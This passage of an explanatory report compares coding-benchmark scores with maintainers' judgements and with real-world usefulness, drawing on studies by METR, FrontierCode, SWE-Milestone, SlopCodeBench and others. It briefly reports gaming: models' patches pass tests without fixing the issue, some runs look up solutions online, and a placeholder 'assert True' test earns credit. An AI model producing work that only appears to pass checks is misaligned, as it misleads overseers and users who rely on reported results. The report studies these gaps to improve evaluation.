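Contest programs are a limited test of maintainability because a short program in a single file leaves little to maintain. CodeScene found duplicated code in only 9 of the 9,600 programs, but this is weak evidence that the models avoid duplication, since there was no existing codebase from which to duplicate code.

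Codility designed the benchmark and sells programming tests to employers, so it benefits if customers believe that a good test should measure more than correct answers. But readers can check the main finding against the detailed results for each problem.

### Eighteen tasks judged by tests and by hand

Repository tasks involve much more code to maintain than contest problems do. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares test results with human judgement on 18 such tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took the tasks from its trial of AI's effect on developers' productivity. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task.

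Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a simple scaffold, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

The contrast between 38% and zero is less informative than it looks because 11 of those 15 patches failed the tests, so only four show what can be wrong with a patch that passes. None of the four was mergeable, but by the calculation used for the five AtCoder problems, that result is compatible with up to about 60% of passing patches being mergeable.

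The faults in the four patches are more informative:

| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

The two groups have similar faults except in the first row. This fits the COMPASS result that working code is not much tidier than code that fails, though the sample is far too small to establish that result.

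One task was to write a function that cuts a string without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The human version counts the characters with a function the library already had. Claude's version adds a function that finds every boundary between characters and then counts them. Tests that compare only the output can't detect this difference.

METR's researchers roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. METR notes that both projects have especially high standards for tests, documentation and style, and that many software teams would have asked for less.

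### Maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a much larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. It asked them to ignore missing tests, because the models had not been told to write any.

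The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human patches that their projects had originally merged and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how inconsistent human review can be. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so the 32% they rejected weren't necessarily bad.

METR adjusted the models' acceptance rates by dividing them by the 68%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept 17 of those 50 patches. Its acceptance rate across all tasks is 17%, which adjusts to 25%. The adjusted rate estimates how often the model would succeed if reviewers accepted every patch as good as the human ones, and it is half the model's test score.

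METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher on average than the adjusted rates at which maintainers accepted their patches, and 35 points higher than the unadjusted rates.

The adjustment itself is uncertain. Because the 68% comes from only 47 patches, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. In the example, the adjusted share of passing patches that are mergeable could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, the share of good patches, g, would have to satisfy

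$$0.34 = 0.68g + 0.10(1-g)$$

where 0.34 is the 17 accepted patches out of 50. This gives a g of 0.41 instead of 0.50. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, but the exact share could easily be ten points higher or lower.

METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed 31 such patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests, but that audit covered tasks that a model had repeatedly failed.

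### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Only the last reason is clearly about maintainability. The first two show that repository tests miss bugs too, so improving only the style of models' code would still leave some patches rejected.

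The reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

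METR warns against treating the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one chance to write a patch and never saw the reviewers' comments. The human patches had usually been through review already, so the study compared first drafts with finished work. A model told to "use the existing function" might well have fixed the problem quickly, and better instructions might have prevented it. A company can't assume that a model scoring 60% on the tests will resolve 60% of its issues without further attention.

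### Whether contest tests miss even more

A repository's tests can catch a patch that breaks the code around it, while contest tests run only the submitted program. If repository tests pass so many patches that maintainers would reject, contest tests are probably even worse at detecting unmaintainable code.

The argument is plausible, but METR's studies don't test it, because the reviewers saw no contest code. Their decisions would also be hard to apply to contest programs, which aren't written for an existing project with its own conventions. In a fair test, engineers might review contest solutions as additions to a library of algorithms, and their rejection rate could be compared with the rate for repository patches that had passed their tests. COMPASS comes closest to this, but it uses CodeScene scores, which are a poor substitute for engineers' decisions.

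Contest scores could help predict maintainability even if contest tests don't measure it. Developers might make each new model better at both solving contest problems and writing maintainable code, so that the models with the highest contest scores also write the most maintainable code. The correlations in COMPASS don't rule this out, because they are calculated across individual programs, and three models are too few to show a pattern across models.

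The little evidence available suggests that models better at contest problems write lower-quality code. In COMPASS, o4-mini-high had the highest correctness and the lowest quality. In METR's study, GPT-5, which had excelled on the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems, did worse on quality than the Anthropic models. But both models came from OpenAI in 2025, so the pattern may reflect how OpenAI trained its models that year more than contest skill.

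### How FrontierCode scores mergeability

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be impractical. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record maintainers' judgement in advance. The paper comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what a patch would need for them to merge it.

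The benchmark checks these criteria in several ways:

- It runs tests of the requested behaviour. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail for choosing a different function name.
- It runs the tests that the model wrote on the old code, where they should fail. A test that already passes there can't be checking the new behaviour.
- It checks which files the patch changes and how large the changes are.
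- It has a language model judge qualities such as readability and whether the patch follows the project's conventions.

Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero because a maintainer would not merge it. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of all criteria that the patch meets. Suppose a task gives 80% of the weight to blockers, 10% to naming and 10% to readability. A patch that fails only on readability scores 90%, while one that fails only a blocker, such as by breaking an existing feature, scores zero.

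One task comes from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The model has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

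Ben introduced this kind of fault into the route planner, and no test of the program's current output could catch it. Whether such a patch is accepted also depends on the maintainer. Another maintainer might have merged it and asked for a correction later. Lu and colleagues accept that such criteria are subjective. To check them, they had each task's author try to get a good score with a bad solution, and write a valid alternative solution to confirm that it passed.

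Cognition reports that its benchmark has a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, meaning that far fewer wrong solutions pass. But SWE-bench Pro is a weak standard, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Cognition keeps its tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

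### Scores from June to October 2026

When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on Main (the 100 hardest of the benchmark's 150 tasks) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives October results for version 1.1 and for a new set of harder tasks.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
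| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |

The best score on Main therefore rose by about 20 points in under five months. Some of that may come from changes between versions 1.0 and 1.1, though Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports one change that could only lower scores: the newer version gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online. Scores also rose within version 1.1, from 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.3% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

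The lower scores on version 2.0 don't mean that the models got worse. Its tasks come from more projects, and the reference solutions change 67% more files. The tasks also have 43% more blockers on average, and a patch has to clear all of them. A model with an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker would clear all of 10 about 60% of the time, but all of 14 only about 49% of the time.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both. A contest problem can't include such an unstated requirement, because its statement must be complete.

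Claude's score of 45.5% may also understate the share of its patches that maintainers would accept. Since failed patches score zero and others can lose points for minor faults, at least 45.5% of the patches, and probably more, must have cleared every blocker. The standard may be stricter than ordinary review, too. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found mistakes in the original. Scoring the original human patches, as METR did, would show how strict the criteria are.

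Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it also sells models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to promote SWE-2, which the company built from Kimi K3. Among the eight models in the table, SWE-2 ranked third on that version but sixth on version 2.0, so the new tasks don't seem designed to favor it.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Rising FrontierCode scores suggest that models now write more mergeable code than they did in June, but they do not necessarily mean that a larger share of the patches that pass tests are mergeable. For example, if the share of a model's patches that pass tests rises from 50% to 80% and the share that are mergeable rises from 25% to 40%, half of the passing patches are still not mergeable.

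In METR's study of models released from mid-2024 to late 2025, acceptance by maintainers improved about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had led the benchmark when they came out, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The gap between test scores and acceptance could therefore have been growing, shrinking or staying the same.

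For 2026, the closest comparison is between FrontierCode and DeepSWE, which scores models by whether their code passes tests. Across the seven models for which Cognition reports both scores, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.54, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.92. Claude Fable 5.1 was second on FrontierCode and sixth on DeepSWE. Between Cognition's SWE-1.7 and SWE-2, the DeepSWE score rose by 35 points, from 37.7% to 73.0%, while the FrontierCode score rose by only 8, from 42.0% to 50.0%. One would expect this if passing tests were easier to improve than mergeability. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, and the DeepSWE tasks may have been at a difficulty where a better model gains more.

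The October table also leaves out some newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced in November with improvements in coding. Repeating METR's study with current models would answer the question more directly, especially if the models could respond to the maintainers' comments in a second round.

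## Performance with dependencies, unclear requirements and changing code

Contests leave out existing code, incomplete requests and the need for each change to work with previously merged patches. Researchers have built benchmarks that include these conditions, most of them in 2026. Models usually score much lower on these benchmarks than on single issues, though the size of the drop depends on how each benchmark counts success.

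### Larger codebases and wider changes

Berndt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models resolved fewer issues when the repository was larger or the fix was complex. These are only correlations, and large projects may also have subtler bugs or stricter tests.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests much larger changes, using 48 tasks from seven Python projects. The agent receives one release of a project and the notes for the next, and has to make all the changes between the two releases. On average, the human version edits 610 lines across 21 files, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench, and 874 tests check the result. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 22.9% of these tasks.

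Much of that drop may come from the number of changes in each task. A release can combine many pull requests, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. If a model had an independent 72.8% chance of fixing each issue, it would fix all five issues in a set about 20% of the time (0.728⁵). The tasks that no system solved combined 14.8 pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest tasks. GPT-5.2 could therefore have handled each change about as well as it handled single issues.

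Another benchmark suggests that models can handle changes across many files if they start from working code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, groups of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. The average milestone changes 27 files. Leading models scored over 80% when each milestone began from the project's own code.

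That score gives partial credit. Recall, R, is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision, P, falls as the agent breaks existing tests:

$$P = \frac{\text{fixed}+1}{\text{fixed}+\text{broken}+1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an agent passes 15 of a milestone's 17 new tests but breaks 5 existing ones, R is 15/17, or 0.88, and P is 16/21, or 0.76, so the score is 0.82. SWE-EVO's main measure would count the same work as a failure. SWE-Milestone also provides a detailed specification that an AI agent wrote from the human patch and people then checked. Scores of 80% on SWE-Milestone and 23% on SWE-EVO could therefore reflect similar ability.

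These benchmarks barely test how models handle changing dependencies. BigCodeBench tests whether models can call many libraries, but not whether they can cope when a library changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from periods of a project's history when the project's dependencies stayed the same. Le and colleagues list dependency updates and security warnings among the reasons for change that SWE-EVO doesn't cover. Fixed packages make tests easier to repeat, but the delivery company's route planner would eventually have to deal with a new version of its mapping service.

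### Missing and unstated requirements

SWE-EVO compares the same models on the same tasks with full and reduced descriptions, which helps measure the effect of unclear requirements. The agent normally receives the release notes and the text of any pull requests and issues they link to, but in a second version it receives only the notes. Le and colleagues report that scores dropped modestly in the second version and that the trends across models stayed the same.

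This is weak evidence that detail doesn't matter, because the models' scores were already low and had little room to fall. A model that scores 25% solves 12 of the 48 tasks, and these are probably the smaller ones, which have few linked pull requests to remove.

Models also misread the full descriptions. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, labelled the main cause of each failure and attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to not following the instructions. Weaker models more often struggled with tools or syntax. Le and colleagues have not yet compared these labels with human judgements.

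In SWE-Milestone, scores were highest when the specification had roughly 500 to 1,500 words. Deng and colleagues suggest that a short specification leaves the agent to find more information, while a long one asks for more work. They did not test different specifications for the same milestone, so they can't separate the effect of a specification's clarity from the effect of the task's size.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures something closer to unstated requirements. The model gets a written specification with examples, but not the tests. Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows, while others check unusual inputs and errors that the model has to anticipate. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests on 66.8% of the tasks, but passed all the new tests on only 28.1%. Part of the difference arises because more tests give a program more chances to fail. The rest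 probably comes from cases the model didn't anticipate. Such cases are easier to find in a contest problem because its statement is complete.

### Improving a repository without a list of faults

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prometheus*, don't tell the agent what is wrong at all. They ask it to improve a repository's general condition while preserving its behaviour. The benchmark covers six areas: tests, code-quality checks, documentation, structure, reproducible installation, and dependencies and security. Two language models rate each area from 1 to 5 before and after the change, using the results of tests and other checks. The improvement in an area is

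$$\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{5-\text{before}}$$

so a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 0.67. The benchmark averages this over the areas that apply.

The benchmark has 60 repositories, and ten models each attempted the 22 public ones once. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash both averaged 0.576, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.529 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.296. These averages exclude attempts that broke existing behaviour, of which Kimi K3 had one and GLM-5.3-Flash five. If those attempts count as zero, Kimi K3 averages 0.550 and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.445.

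As a control, the researchers added the same template of standard files to ten of the repositories without looking at the code. This template scored 0.272. It included the test `assert True`, which passes whatever the software does. In one repository, that test earned credit even though a code checker still reported 117 errors. Only Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash clearly beat the better of two such templates on most of the ten repositories.

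The scores partly reflect whether a repository contains files that look like good practice. Nearly all of the ten models improved testing in most repositories, but structure was the weakest or joint-weakest area for eight of them. When they aren't told what to fix, models seem better at adding standard components such as tests than at finding what a particular project needs.

### Why a shortcut costs more later

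One of the SlopCodeBench problems shows why repeated change is a different kind of test. The agent builds a tool for searching source code, in five steps:

1. Search Python files for text.
2. Support JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Replace what the search finds.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

Suppose one developer takes a shortcut and writes separate code for every combination of language and feature. A second developer writes each feature once, so that it works with any language, and describes each language once. A rough count of the pieces of code each has to write is:

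| Step | Shortcut | General design | Shortcut, running total | General design, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

After the first step, both programs pass the same tests, and the shortcut has taken half as much work as the other design. The shortcut is still ahead after the second step, but the third and fourth steps take three times as much work with it, and by the end it has taken twice as much work. In general, the shortcut needs a piece for every combination of feature and language (3 × 6), while the other design needs one piece for each feature and one for each language (3 + 6).

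More code also means more mistakes. If each piece independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 63% for the second developer's nine pieces and 40% for the first developer's 18.

A benchmark that stopped after the first step would give both programs full marks. Better tests of that step wouldn't distinguish them, because the shortcut meets all of that step's requirements. A maintainer could object to the shortcut, but only by predicting what users will want next. If nobody asked for a second language, the shortcut would have been the better choice.

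### Agents that extend their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems like this one, with 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its earlier reasoning. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models in the scaffolds that developers normally use. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote code that passed every test, including those from earlier steps, on 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed a whole problem.

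The last result is less bad than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 would probably complete none of the 36 problems even if its code never became harder to extend. It passed all the new tests on 28.1% of the steps. If its successes on different steps were independent, it would complete a five-step problem about 0.2% of the time, or 0.06 of the 36 problems on average.

Changes over the course of a problem are more informative. The success rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a step rose 2.2 times. The code also deteriorated by a measure called erosion, which compares functions using their cyclomatic complexity and length:

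$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and eight functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 120/216, or 0.56.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 Python repositories on GitHub. It increased in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the repositories. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function step by step from 38 lines to 240, with near-identical pairs of branches for seven options. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' code, but each agent step adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a single line.

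The researchers then asked some of the models to avoid wordy and over-complicated code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3-Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 with no change in that share. If erosion were the main reason for later failures, reducing it should have raised the share. The erosion measure may miss the design faults that matter most. For example, the search tool's shortcut could consist of 18 short functions and have no erosion.

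### Taking a real project through successive versions

The harm done by an agent's earlier code is hard to measure with SlopCodeBench, because the later steps may be inherently harder. SWE-Milestone makes this harm easier to measure by testing the same milestones in two ways. In the continuous version, the agent keeps working on its own code, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has finished those it depends on.

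Deng and colleagues tested 12 models from late 2025 and early 2026. When models worked through the milestones continuously, building on their own code, the best score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with over 80% when each milestone started from the project's code. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on the continuous sequence. The tasks were the same, so the drop must come from the agent's own earlier code and the demands of a long session.

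The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they broke more and more of what already worked. In the earlier example, the agent passed 15 of 17 new tests and broke 5 existing ones, for a score of 0.82. If it had broken 60 instead, precision would have fallen to 16/76 and the score to 0.34, even though the agent had added just as much. A single early bug can make tests fail in dozens of later milestones, so a low score may reflect a few bugs that the agent never fixed as well as new ones introduced along the way.

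SWE-CI also starts from real projects. Its 100 tasks cover development periods that average 233 days and 71 commits. One agent, the architect, sees which of the later version's tests fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, changes the code. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Most models broke at least one passing test in more than 75% of tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. The rules probably made this harder to avoid than it would be in practice, because neither agent may run the tests. The programmer therefore can't do what an engineer normally would, which is check that nothing broke before handing over the work.

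The benchmark's score can give later rounds more weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i}$$

Here a_i measures progress towards the final version after round i. Suppose one model's progress over three rounds is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and another's is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both score 0.6 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.69. When the researchers increased γ, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the ranking, and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. The best model may therefore depend on whether a team needs quick progress or a codebase that still works months later.

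### Contest scores and evolving code

None of these five studies also tests its models on contest problems, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the models that do best on them also do best on evolving code. The closest comparison combines two sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating on LiveCodeBench Pro was 448 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, so on a problem that the newer model would solve half the time, the older one would succeed only 7% of the time. But in Deng and colleagues' continuous test, which used the same scaffold for both, the newer model scored 23.3% and the older one 24.3%. One pair of models can't establish a pattern, but this one shows that a large gain on contest problems doesn't guarantee a gain on evolving code.

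SWE-bench Verified tests models on single repository issues. For the 15 models with SWE-bench Verified scores in Le and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between those scores and SWE-EVO scores is 0.79 with the SWE-agent scaffold and 0.64 with OpenHands. The models vary widely in ability, from GPT-4o to GLM-5, which tends to raise correlations. Contest problems have less in common with a software release than single issues do, so they probably predict SWE-EVO scores less well.

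### Stronger models and better scaffolds

Many of these results are from models that have since been replaced, and newer models have usually done better. Deng and colleagues found large gains between successive models in the continuous version of SWE-Milestone:

| Models | Earlier score (%) | Later score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 25.9 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 15.2 | 29.6 |
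| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | 13.5 | 28.9 |

In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026.

Progress on SlopCodeBench has been slower. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models from autumn 2026. Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated.

| | All tests, including earlier steps (%) | New tests only (%) | Core tests (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
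|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 57.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human repositories | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra passed every test on only three more of the 196 steps than GPT-5.5 did. Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository, but more eroded. Progress may be slow because extending their own code is still hard for models, or because many of the remaining tests check behaviour that a reasonable developer wouldn't guess from the specification. The benchmark's designers confirmed that each problem could be solved in principle, but that doesn't show how many steps an experienced human team would pass.

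Better scaffolds help on some repository tasks. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of tasks with only a command line and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, improved from 37.4% to 52.1%.

SWE-EVO shows even larger differences between scaffolds. GLM-5 solved 8.3% of the tasks in OpenHands and 37.5% in SWE-agent, and GLM-4.7 solved 4.2% and 39.6%. But the SWE-agent scores conflict with other figures in the paper. Le and colleagues give 25% as the best result and say that about 64% of the tasks were left unsolved by every combination of model and scaffold, which would limit any single score to about 36%.

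In the continuous version of SWE-Milestone, the scaffold made little difference to the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 36.3% in Claude Code and 38.0% in OpenHands. A stricter scaffold might do more, for example by requiring all existing tests to pass before the agent starts the next milestone, as many software teams do before merging a change. That would catch many of the faults that accumulated in SWE-Milestone, but not the search tool's shortcut, which passes every test until somebody asks for another language.

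## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in real work

The most direct test of predictive validity compares models' benchmark scores with their performance in real work. Very few studies do this, and the best of them tested models that are now old.

One reason is that the sample size is the number of models, not the number of programmers. A thousand programmers using one model can give a precise estimate of how useful it is, but they add only one point to a graph of contest scores against usefulness. By the approximation used earlier for the ten base models, a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With 30 programmers per model, hiring all 870 for a week at $50 an hour would cost about $1.7 million, and many of the models would be out of date before the results appeared.

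The researchers would also have to assign models to developers at random. If a company's best developers choose the newest model, their results will make it look better than it is. Companies that pay for several models could run this kind of trial on their own staff, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a direct test. In the study, 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, worked either without AI or with one of seven models. Some models completed code as the programmer typed, while others answered questions in a chat window. Each programmer had 35 minutes to finish as many short tasks as possible. The tasks included solving algorithmic problems from HumanEval, rearranging data and editing existing code. A model received a task's description only if the programmer typed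 it in.

People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The table combines each model's typing and chat versions and lists the models from lowest to highest HumanEval score.

| Model | Change in time per task (seconds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 | – |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | −60 | 0.10 |

The weakest model saved no time and the three stronger ones probably did, so HumanEval scores gave some indication of usefulness. They ranked those three less well. The rank correlation between HumanEval score and time saved is 0.4, but the order could easily be chance, because there were only four models and the time saved differed by at most 18 seconds among the top three. GPT-4o's result is also less reliable because the researchers added it later, without random assignment. No model led people to complete significantly more tasks.

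Larger benchmark gains did not bring proportionally larger time savings. In the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful beyond a certain point. The intervals overlap too much to confirm this, and both improvements may have helped users equally.

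One reason to expect smaller returns, however, is that a better model shortens only the time spent writing code. Suppose a programmer spends 400 seconds on a task: 250 reading it, deciding what to do and checking the result, and 150 writing code. Ignoring the time lost to wrong answers, a model that writes the code correctly 40% of the time saves 60 seconds on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 120. Doubling the benchmark score therefore reduces the total time from 340 seconds to 280, or by 18%, and even a perfect model could not reduce it below 250.

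The benefit also depended on the kind of task. With AI, people spent 26.3% less time on data tasks and 17.1% less on editing, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Still, HumanEval consists of short algorithmic problems, so the models may have helped least with the kind of task used to score them.

HumanEval problems are easier than contest problems, and an experienced programmer could finish any of the study's tasks within 20 minutes. The study's benchmark and tasks therefore only approximate contest benchmarks and real work, and its percentages probably don't apply to either.

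### Choices inside a code editor

RealHumanEval also shows that users' opinions of a model may not match how much time it saves them. CodeLlama-34b saved users about a minute per task, while CodeLlama-7b saved them no time. Yet users accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, and rated the larger model less helpful (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2). Users complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat version took about twice as long to answer as the others.

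Opinions are much easier to collect than working times, and developers can give them during their normal work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered programmers a free code editor extension that showed two suggestions from different models. The user could accept either or keep typing. Over three months, 1,642 people made 11,604 choices among ten models.

The researchers used these choices to rank the models with the same kind of formula as contest ratings, but compared each model with another model instead of with a problem. The resulting ranking was almost uncorrelated with the models' rankings on LiveCodeBench, LiveBench and BigCodeBench, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes was higher, at 0.62. Chi and colleagues think that people's preferences reflect something that fixed benchmarks don't measure.

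These figures are very imprecise because there are so few models. If all ten models appeared on both lists, the 95% interval would run from −0.71 to 0.53 for the −0.15 figure and from −0.02 to 0.90 for the 0.62 figure. The contest format is probably not the whole explanation, because BigCodeBench's library tasks predicted developers' choices no better than LiveCodeBench did.

Users' choices may be an unreliable measure of usefulness. Users accepted the upper suggestion 86% of the time. The extension put the suggestions in random order, so this bias didn't favour any model, but it probably hid differences between them. Suppose users take the upper suggestion without comparing the two in 72% of cases and choose on merit in the other 28%. They would then accept the upper one 86% of the time, and a model they prefer 60% of the time on merit would be chosen only 53% of the time. The real share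 of careless choices may be lower than 72%, since users took a median of six seconds to accept the upper suggestion.

The extension also required models to fill a gap in the middle of a file, which chat models do badly without special instructions. In separate tests, the researchers' instructions raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate at this task from 7.4% to 49%. A model's rank could therefore depend partly on how well the instructions suited it.

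A comparison within Copilot Arena avoids some of these problems because it uses the same extension and the same kind of vote throughout. Chi and colleagues compared how often each model won on algorithmic code and on frontend and backend application code. In 14 of the 45 pairs of models, one model's win rate against the other differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two kinds of code. Between Python and other languages, win rates differed by that much in only 3 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did relatively better on application code against four of its rivals, while Llama 3.1 405B did relatively worse against four of its own.

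Some of these changes must be due to chance. Algorithmic code made up 18% of the activity, so if the votes were evenly spread, each pair of models would have had only about 46 votes on such code. But the pattern suggests that developers who want help with an application should not choose a model by how well it writes algorithms. The researchers suspect that some models were trained on too many contest-style problems.

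### METR's productivity trials

METR measured real work more directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

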